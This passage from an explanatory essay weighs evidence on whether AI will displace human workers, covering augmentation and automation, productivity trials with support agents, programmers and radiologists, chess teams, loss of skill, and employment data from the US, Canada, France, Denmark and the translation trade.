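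New tasks won't necessarily go to people. In the past they usually did, because each machine did only one kind of work, but a general AI system may attempt a new task as soon as someone thinks of it. People would keep an edge at tasks so new that AI has few examples to learn from, though that edge would shrink as AI came to need fewer examples. So new tasks protect workers only while AI can't do every task, including those nobody has thought of yet.

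### Work that people want from people

Some customers care who does the work. Spectators still pay to watch human chess players, who haven't beaten the best software for two decades. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss an older example, a Jewish ceremony in which parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver coins to a member of the priestly families. Benzell thinks that AI, by definition, can't take that payment. Fradkin can easily imagine a virtual priest, but Benzell answers that a human rabbi decides whether the ceremony counts.

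Restrepo doubts that people's preference for human workers is as firm as it sounds. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour, and whether parents would refuse a better treatment for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. These examples are persuasive because patients and parents mainly want a result. They have little bearing on weddings, funerals or concerts, where the people taking part are much of what the customer pays for.

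Even a small share of spending could support good wages in a very rich economy. Smith imagines average income reaching $10 million a year, when people would hardly notice paying $300 for a haircut. If they spent just 1% of that income on work they wanted a person to do, it would come to $100,000 per person.

People may not want that many services performed by humans. Fradkin suggests that the world needs only so many live music performances. If a small group owned most of the wealth, each of them would want no more haircuts and concerts than anyone else, so total demand could be small. The critic in *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares this work to riding horses. People still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer than they once kept for transport.

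Some customers can still prefer a person even when AI does every task better, because they are buying more than the task. How much this preference will matter is guesswork. Benzell gives a less than one in ten chance that labour's share of income falls below 1% within a century of human-level AI, mainly because of work like a priest's. He thinks a large fall in that share is more than 90% likely, perhaps from about 60% today to between 5% and 20%. He still gives a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher than now, and Fradkin gives 80%.

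## Can people keep pace by working with the machine?

Working with AI makes many people faster, and it usually helps beginners most. But people keep a place in a task only while they add something the machine can't do alone. In chess, they did so for about a decade after programs overtook the champions. In some kinds of medical diagnosis, that period may already be ending.

A common reply to the legend is that John Henry should have put down his hammer and picked up the drill. That was reasonable advice in the 1870s, because machine drills still needed crews and mining was growing fast. But running a drill depended more on a feel for machinery than on a strong swing, so the best hammer man had no special advantage in getting the job. The one-man drill later reduced the crews.

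### The argument for augmentation

Economists distinguish augmentation, technology that lets people do more, from automation, technology that replaces people in work they already do. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that both make an economy richer but that the gains are distributed differently. An employer who needs a worker's knowledge to produce anything has to bargain with that worker. Once a machine has the same knowledge, the worker loses that leverage and depends on whoever controls the machine. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a person's. The trap is an economy full of such machines, where people without power have no way to improve their position.

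Brynjolfsson thinks that augmentation has mattered more than automation for most of the past two centuries. Median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, partly because a builder with a bulldozer is worth far more to an employer than one with a shovel. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and free pots, but their doctors would still have treated disease with incense. He says engineers and managers keep choosing automation anyway. Engineers like goals they know are possible because people already achieve them, and managers can swap a machine into one task without reorganising the rest.

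The same technology can automate one person's work and augment another's. Satellite navigation automated the knowledge of London's streets that taxi drivers spend years acquiring, and it augmented the abilities of everyone else who could drive. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have raised this sort of objection to Brynjolfsson. His advice is also aimed at the people who design and buy technology. Workers can learn to use a tool, but they don't decide whether the next version will still require a worker.

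Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, add a claim about design. (Autor is a labour economist, and Manyika is a senior executive at Google.) They argue that a tool built to do a whole task, but not quite able to, also makes a bad partner, because it gets in the way of the expert who has to make up for its failures. Their main example is CheXpert, a program for reading chest X-rays. It outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists in an experiment by researchers at MIT, yet radiologists who saw its predictions did no better on average. They often overruled it when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure. The program gave no reasons, and it had no access to the patient's history. (Autor and Manyika write that the radiologists' accuracy declined, but the researchers' own sentence, which they quote, says only that it did not improve.)

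Autor and Manyika's model of a good partner is the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows a plane's speed and path in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot keeps flying, so there is no sudden handover if the display fails. Airlines have found that planes have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with the display than when they use automatic landing. Autor and Manyika recommend this kind of tool only where full automation is out of reach. In August 2025 they expected AI to fall short of full automation for most of the next decade, and their advice applies only as long as that forecast holds.

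### What happened when people got help

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and those with it resolved 15% more problems an hour. Less experienced and weaker agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and most skilled became slightly faster but slightly worse.

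In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a randomised trial of 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of the agents could see an AI assistant's diagnosis of the customer's problem and its proposed solution, and they used these in roughly a fifth of their chats. Access cut the time needed to identify a problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose slightly, but just as many customers came back within three days with the same problem.

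The best fifth of Alibaba's agents got lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers had to contact the company again. Agents there handle two or three chats at once, and the best ones took longer to return to each customer when they used the assistant. Everyone in the trial was fairly new, so it provides little evidence about veterans.

The evidence on programmers has changed with the tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, nearly all of which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. Experts in economics and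 machine learning had predicted a saving of nearly 40%.

These programmers knew their code very well and worked to high standards, so the AI tools of early 2025 could add little. METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers were 4% faster, but both margins of error include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take twenty hours by hand but two with AI. AI helps most on such tasks, so the real gain was probably larger.

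METR has since given all participants the same task. In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), they had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. A better tool made people about 1.8 times as fast within a year, which is a good reason to use it. The result also fits the John Henry argument, because the improvement came from the machine.

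The longest record comes from a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its programmers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The monthly number per active programmer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the company met its target in the tenth month. Programmers don't seem to have doubled their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical change got longer and more of the changes added features or fixed bugs.

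Other things were also changing at the company, so He and colleagues compared programmers only with coworkers in the same month, and put the gain from AI at about 46%. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though productive people may simply use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022. The estimate for older ones was only 12% and uncertain, which fits METR's early result for experts on mature projects. The company paid for as much AI as anyone wanted, so He and colleagues think an average firm would gain less.

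The most convincing case for partnership comes from medicine. In the Swedish mammography trial, two radiologists read every scan in the comparison group, as is usual in Europe. In the AI group, software scored each scan for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with far fewer readings, as noted above, and Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported no more false alarms than in the comparison group. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but this difference was small enough to be chance.

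That result limits Autor and Manyika's claim, because software that can't replace a radiologist still worked well as an aid. A likely reason is that the trial used a fixed rule to set how many people read each scan, whereas the radiologists using CheXpert had to judge case by case how far to trust it. The trial had no group in which the software read scans alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

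### Chess teams

Chess has the longest history of people working with machines that had already beaten them. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov in which each man consulted a computer. It ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. He lost much of his advantage when both players had a machine to catch tactical errors.

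For some years, people clearly improved on what chess engines could do alone. Engines calculated well but planned badly, so a team could run several, notice where they disagreed and spend its time on those positions. In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. The entrants included grandmasters with strong machines and Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than a strong player or a strong machine.

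As late as 2014, in a chess event that included both human-engine teams and engines playing alone, the teams won 53 games and the engines 42. The margin is thin and depends on how many of each entered. The human contribution then gradually faded as engines made fewer mistakes that a person could spot. From 2017, programs that learned by playing themselves showed better long-term judgement than grandmasters. Correspondence chess still lets players consult engines for days over each move, and almost every game at the top now ends in a draw. Someone who overrules a top engine today will usually make the move worse.

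In chess, working with an engine kept people competitive for perhaps ten years after the strongest players had stopped beating engines on their own. It mostly helped people who were good at running engines, and few of the old champions were.

### How a partner becomes a drag

A person contributes less as the machine improves, even if the person never gets worse. For example, suppose each case has two possible answers, the person is right 80% of the time, and the person's errors are independent of the machine's. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The table shows how often they disagree, and how accurate the team would be if the person always knew which answer was right in those cases.

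| Machine's accuracy | Cases where they disagree | Machine right when they disagree | Best possible team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 37% | 94% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 98% |
| 99% | 21% | 96% | 99.8% |

If the machine is right 90% of the time, the person and machine together beat the machine alone only if the person settles more than 69% of their disagreements correctly. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the person has to settle more than 96% correctly, and even settling all of them correctly would fix fewer than one case in a hundred. The gain is smaller still if the person and the machine tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

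Experiments before 2024 broadly match this. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination beat the better of the two when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and did worse when the AI was. The losses were in tasks that involved choosing between options. Tasks that involved making something, such as a text or an image, looked more promising, but only about one result in ten came from them.

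A later study of diagnosis had a similar result. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the doctors who worked without it. The researchers had written GPT-4's instructions carefully, and the doctors had no training in writing them, which may explain part of the gap. Autor and Manyika cite a more encouraging study of 2,133 medical cases, in which combinations of doctors and AI models diagnosed more accurately than either did alone, because they made different mistakes. That study pooled answers the doctors and models had given separately, so no doctor had to decide when to overrule the machine.

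In support work and in METR's first trial, the machine held back the experts. If other fields follow the pattern in chess, an AI system slows an expert down at first, then helps, and finally does better without the expert. Programming seems to be in the middle of that sequence. METR measured a slowdown at first and a probable gain about a year later, and people still contribute a good deal to ordinary projects. None of the models Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for its staff. In contest programming, where AI now beats every finalist, a human partner would probably add little.

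Nobody can say how long the middle period will last in a given job. It should be shorter where answers are quick to check and developers have plenty of examples, and longer where the person knows things about the client or patient that the machine is never given.

### A faster pace and more to check

The mandate to double output led programmers at the company to work more, which the count of pull requests didn't measure. They worked on their code 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He et al. estimate that the extra days explain at most a fifth of the added output.

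Reviewing suffered more. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle and looked at them less closely. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewers covered most of the gap, and the share of changes the company had to undo did not rise.

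*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, found that code reviews took longer and involved more comments after firms adopted AI agents. A larger share of changes also needed revision. Programmers wrote more code, but the amount of finished software did not rise by as much.

Better AI tools can also lead people to check the output less carefully. Ni and colleagues cite work by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who found that people often put in less effort as their tools improve, which he calls falling asleep at the wheel.

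Workers may not keep the time that AI saves them. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers telling the software company Atlassian that AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, although the tools had improved. Managers may have raised their expectations until the saved hours became part of the normal week. Or many of the 68% may never have saved that much time, since METR's programmers badly misjudged their own speed. Engineering leaders in the survey said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

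Nelson explains that steel drivers defended themselves against a rising pace by agreeing on a stint, a set amount of work, and shunning men who exceeded it. They sang hammer songs to keep time and to warn one another that the hammer had killed John Henry "but it won't kill me." A stint works when the crew controls the pace and can see who exceeds it. At the software company, management set the pace and published the target, records showed each person's output, and a programmer could get ahead by starting another agent. Stints also never protected anyone from the drill, because a slower crew made each foot of hole more expensive and so made the machine worth buying sooner.

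### Losing the skill

People who hand a task to a machine tend to get worse at it. Autor and Manyika describe the loss of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, drawing on an account by the engineer and historian David Mindell. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the startled crew stalled an aircraft that was still flying well. A known technique would have saved it, but the pilots had little recent practice in flying by hand.

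The most discussed evidence about AI comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors did without AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

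The study compared detection rates before and after AI was introduced, without random assignment, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The doctors also did 734 examinations with AI in the later period, bringing the centres' total to 1,382, up from 795, and busier doctors may miss more. Their detection rate with AI was 25.3%, still below the earlier rate without it, possibly because the patients or the workload had changed. A drop of six percentage points in three months is still worrying, and hospitals can easily check for it by having doctors do some examinations without AI.

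Beginners have a different problem, since they may never acquire the skill. In an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and they did not finish significantly faster. Customer support agents, by contrast, did seem to learn from their assistant. When the one that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. The difference may be that the support assistant kept showing agents how a good colleague would answer, and they had to read each reply before sending it, whereas a programmer can accept working code without understanding it.

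### Who gets the gain

Suppose a translation agency employs five people who each earn $200 and translate ten pages a day, and software lets one of them do all fifty pages. If customers still want fifty pages, the agency can save $800 a day, less the cost of the software. If rival agencies have the same software, they will compete on price, and most of the saving will go to customers. The remaining translator now produces five times as much, but she is in a poor position to ask for a raise because four people who can do her job have just become available. Her pay would rise only if using the software well were a rare skill, or if cheaper translation brought in enough new work to keep the others busy.

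The same tool can therefore make a worker more productive and easier to replace. In the support study, the assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, and passed on their methods to everyone. After two months with it, new agents performed about as well as colleagues with six months' experience and no assistant. Beginners and the company gained, while the best agents lost part of their lead without necessarily being paid for their contribution to the assistant. Brynjolfsson had described the general mechanism, in which a person owns the knowledge in their head, but once software holds a copy, a company can own that copy and move it around.

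AI tools don't always narrow the gaps between workers. At the software company, programmers from junior to principal grade gained by similar proportions. Managers gained most, with output up by about 86%. Many managers had written little code before, so AI let them do some of the work they used to delegate.

The gains from AI leave programmers and their employer plenty to bargain over. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per programmer on its main AI tool. At the $120 an hour used earlier for a software engineer, a month's work costs about $19,200, so the employer paid less than 5% more and got perhaps 46% more pull requests. Even if many of those extra changes were worth little, most of the value went to someone other than the AI supplier. Programmers with scarce knowledge of the company's systems could claim some of it, but those a newcomer with the same tool could replace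 would have trouble doing so.

A freelancer who learns the tool before her rivals keeps the whole gain for a while, because she can charge the old price for work that takes half the time. Once they catch up, the price falls and she needs the tool just to stay in business. Learning the tool early is good advice for one person, but it can't give everyone a lead.

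## Is AI displacing workers now?

AI is not yet displacing workers on a large scale anywhere that economists have good records. Employment in the United States and Canada has grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, even in most jobs where AI could do much of the work. But fewer young people are entering those jobs in the United States and France, and economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

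### How the studies work

Most studies start with an AI exposure score for each occupation. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, 2024), which used an American government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. People and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. In the version most studies use, a task counts as 1 if the model alone could do this, one half if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average across its tasks. For example, if a job has twenty tasks and a model could halve the time for eight alone and six more with extra software, its score is (8 + 3) ÷ 20, or 0.55.

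The score describes what AI could do, but not whether anyone uses it for the work or whether it replaces or helps the worker. Some researchers therefore add records of actual use. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, sorts conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, by task and by whether people hand the task over or work through it with the model.

Researchers then join the scores to payroll records or official surveys, rank occupations by exposure, and subtract the change in employment since late 2022 in less exposed jobs from the change in more exposed ones. Feigenbaum and Gross made a similar comparison for telephone operators, but the towns they studied switched to dial in different years, whereas ChatGPT became available to every employer in the same month. The estimate therefore includes the effects of anything else that hurt office jobs more than manual ones at about that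 time.

Other things also changed during this period. The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023, which hurts software companies whose investors must wait years for profits. Many of these companies had also overhired during the pandemic. Remote work spread mostly through computer-based jobs, which are the ones with high AI exposure scores.

### Young workers on American payrolls

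The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the records continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. The picture was different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. To keep pace, exposed employment would have had to reach 110% of its old level, and it reached only 89%:

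shortfall = (110 − 89) ÷ 110 ≈ 19%

Older workers in the same exposed occupations showed no comparable gap.

The 19% measures how far employment in exposed jobs fell relative to employment in other jobs, so it can overstate the share of jobs lost. Suppose 570 of 1,000 young workers are in exposed jobs and 430 are in other jobs, which is about the real split. If 52 of them take one of the other jobs instead of an exposed one, exposed employment falls by 9% and other employment rises by 12%. The shortfall is then 19%, although nobody is out of work. In the actual data, total employment in this age group fell by 1.9% while it grew in every older group, so moves into other jobs did not make up for the whole loss. But the number of missing jobs is much smaller than 19% suggests.

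The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young workers rather than pushing them out. Both hiring and departures have slowed across the American economy since 2022, and young workers' likelihood of leaving fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the divergence in the number of people employed, while base pay barely adjusted. This counts against the simplest version of the wage ceiling, in which workers keep a task for a while by accepting less pay. Employers usually leave a post empty rather than offer a beginner half the usual salary to compete with software.

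The gap has grown since the first version of the paper in August 2025, though by less than the headlines imply. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16% decline after adjusting for changes at each firm. The 2026 version leads with a simpler comparison without this adjustment, which shows a decline of 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026.

### Could something else explain the gap?

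Critics attacked the paper as soon as it appeared, Fortune (2026) recalls. The Stanford economists have since tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in other ways. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth, at firms with records back to 2018. (These figures are in percentage points and compare only the top and bottom groups, so they differ slightly from the 19%.)

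| Also allowing for | Gap, in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | ± 7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ± 8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ± 9 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | ± 10 |
| All of these | 8.0 | ± 11 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. It kept widening until June 2026, nearly two years after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates, when any effect of expensive borrowing should have been fading.

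Education matters much more. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap, and the margin of error then includes zero. Either something other than AI has made life harder for recent graduates, or AI has, because it is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the jobs exposed to AI are mostly graduate jobs. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds, which favours the AI explanation.

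Economists also disagree about whether remote work explains the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million hires and found that the effect largely disappeared once they separated it from remote work, according to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Managers may be reluctant to hire beginners they would have to train remotely. But when the Stanford group applied Lambert and Schindler's measure to the payroll data, most of the gap remained. The results may differ partly because Lambert and Schindler counted hires while the Stanford group counted people on payrolls, but the conflict is unresolved.

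The data have two other weaknesses. Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although exposed jobs had returned to about their old relative position by November 2022. The gap is also bigger in the payroll data than in national surveys. The firms in the payroll sample are larger than average, and all of them survived the whole period.

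The best evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. In occupations where Claude users mostly hand whole tasks to the model, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 points for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of such use. The association weakened steadily with age. Where people mostly work with the model, young workers' employment did not fall in the same way, and that of workers over 40 rose slightly. High interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. The classification is rough because Claude sorted the conversations, and not fully impartial because Anthropic sells Claude.

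AI has probably caused some of the American shortfall, but how much is uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as early indicators, not estimates of cause and effect.

### Canada

Statistics Canada found that hiring of young workers fell less in jobs exposed to AI than in jobs with low exposure, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The agency used labour force surveys to compare the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily take over. If AI were the main reason that young Canadians struggle to find work, hiring should have fallen more in the exposed jobs.

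In computer programming, the apparent effect of AI depends heavily on the starting date. The hiring rate in Canadian jobs with a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9% between the two periods, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so most of the decline came before ChatGPT. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, thinks some firms were correcting for having hired too many people in the pandemic. He also lists American tariffs and the rapid growth and later slowing of immigration as factors whose effects are hard to separate from AI's.

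The pattern of youth unemployment also suggests a cause other than AI. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) finds that the weakness is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers work mostly in places such as shops and restaurants, where chatbots do little of the work. Employers in general are hiring less without laying off more people. In the three months to November 2025, the Canadian hiring rate was 22% below its 2017 to 2019 average and the lay-off rate was 9% below, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site.

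The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI have had increasing trouble finding work, although workers in exposed and less exposed jobs lose or leave their jobs at similar rates. The Logic reports that the estimated gap between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025.

Both findings can be right, because the share of job seekers who find work can fall while employers hire at the same rate. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people and hires 30 a month, a rate of 3%. If 100 people are looking for this work, 30% of them find it each month. If 200 are looking, only 15% do. If universities produced more programmers than firms wanted to hire, this would happen with or without AI.

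### France

In October 2026 the Banque de France published *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*. It found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

In France, hiring on permanent contracts is sensitive to employers' expectations because these contracts are difficult and expensive to end. An employer who suspects that software will do the work in three years has good reason not to offer one now. Hiring could therefore fall before AI has taken over any tasks, because employers expect it to improve. A firm that turns out to be wrong can start hiring again.

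Genre and Parpais (2026) report a central bank survey of about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees, conducted between February and April 2026. Two-thirds were using generative AI, mostly in support functions, and 31% of those had already seen productivity gains. Over the next three years, they expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment.

Banque de France (2026) found that euro-area manufacturing and services firms using AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because an expanding firm has more money for new software and more reason to buy it.

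The French Treasury thinks it is too early to measure AI's total effect on employment, because the technology is recent and firms make only modest use of it (DG Trésor, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, 2026). However, it identifies a first round of redundancies attributable to AI, mainly in finance and IT.

### Denmark

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) compares people in the same occupation whose employers did or did not encourage them to use chatbots. A change in interest rates or a slump in the software business would affect both groups. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, journalism and software development.

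"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in any of the eleven occupations it studied, and its estimates rule out an average change of more than 1%. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, roughly an hour a week, but little of that gain led to higher pay.

The Danish result is the strongest evidence against early displacement, but it provides little evidence about beginners. Most of the people surveyed already had jobs, while the American shortfall consists of people whom firms never hired. The records also end in 2024, before AI agents could do much. Comparing firms can miss some of the harm to workers. If a translation agency that adopts AI takes customers from one that doesn't, workers at the second agency lose out because of AI, but the study counts them as unaffected.

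The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. US payroll counts show a shortfall of beginners in jobs exposed to AI. Danish data show that established workers' pay and hours held steady, and US payroll data show the same. Of the three results, only Statistics Canada's hiring rates clearly conflict with the claim that AI is shutting young people out of jobs, though Canada also had unusually large shocks from trade and immigration.

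### Translators

Averages over many occupations could hide heavy displacement in the few whose work AI can mostly do. Written translation is probably the best case to check, because free software has done it passably for more than a decade and language models now do it well.

*Lost in Translation*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025), compares American local labour markets from 2010 to 2023. Where people took up Google Translate faster, translators' employment grew more slowly, by about 0.7 percentage points for each extra percentage point of use. Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimate that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translating jobs.

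The number of interpreters and translators in the US still grew, from about 58,000 in 2010 to about 75,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Adding the 28,000 jobs in Frey and Llanos-Paredes's estimate would make the 2024 total more than a third larger. In 2012 the bureau expected the occupation to grow by 42% in a decade, but it now expects growth of about 2%.

Median pay for translators and interpreters rose 37%, from $43,300 in 2010 to about $59,400 in 2024. Consumer prices rose about 44%, so their pay lost roughly 5% of its buying power. Interpreters translate speech in hospitals and courtrooms, where a machine's mistake can do serious harm, so translators who work only on text have probably done worse than the average.

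Translators' reports suggest that AI is already displacing some workers. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, surveyed its members and got about 800 replies. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower. The figures are also nearly three years old, and the software has improved a great deal since.

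Many agencies now ask translators to correct a machine's draft, and pay less per word for this than for a fresh translation. Something similar happened to handloom weavers, whose pay fell for years while their numbers held up. Employment counts would not show this kind of harm, and neither would payroll records, since many translators are freelancers.

### When employers blame AI for lay-offs

Company announcements are poor evidence for or against displacement by AI. The American recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. In 2025 it counted about 1.2 million cuts, of which employers attributed about 55,000 to AI, consistent with The Globe and Mail's figure of under 5%. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people every month, mostly without announcement, so the cuts attributed to AI came to about 0.3%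 of the year's layoffs and dismissals.

An employer may blame AI for layoffs because it sounds better to investors than falling sales or a hiring mistake. Gizmodo reports that critics have accused companies of using AI as a scapegoat, and the Globe's columnist writes that Amazon admitted its cuts were reversing excessive hiring during the pandemic. Other employers have reason not to say that AI is replacing workers, since staff who expect to lose their jobs to a system are unlikely to help install it.

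Lay-off announcements also miss the main way AI seems to reduce employment, which is that firms hire fewer junior workers. PwC's global chairman said the accounting firm had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026 because it now had AI. No count of lay-offs would include those jobs, and nobody can check how many of them PwC would otherwise have filled.

Surveys of firms find little change in employment so far. Almost 90% of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no effect on their number of employees, according to Statistics Canada figures in Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon*.

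### The whole economy

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast, because firms would produce as much with fewer people. For example, if software took over 5% of all paid hours and output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by about 5.3% (1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.053).

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years and close to the average since 1947. Widespread displacement in that year seems unlikely given such ordinary growth. But AI could have added half a percentage point without anyone noticing, because the rate often changes by more than that from one quarter to the next.

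The share of income going to workers seems to give the John Henry argument more support. International Business Times reported in December 2026 that wages and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that the year was on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which they made up less than half. (The share of about 60% used in the earlier calculations is higher mainly because it includes the labour of the self-employed and leaves out some kinds of income, such as certain taxes.) One percentage point of gross domestic income is more than $300 billion a year.

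Labour's share of income was about 58% in 1970 and had been falling for decades before chatbots were widely used. It can also fall without displacement. When chip makers and cloud companies earn large profits from building data centres, national income rises by more than wages do, even if every worker keeps the same job at the same pay. The decline is in the direction that Restrepo's model predicts for an economy with abundant compute, but it is not evidence that AI has brought the economy to that point.

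Firms' use of AI is still limited. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to a Census Bureau survey from late 2026, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In a French survey, the share was two-thirds, which is higher partly because the survey left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, and such firms make up most American businesses. Among the French firms, use rose from 64% of those with 20 to 49 employees to 83% of those with at least 1,000.

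### Why small effects fit both sides

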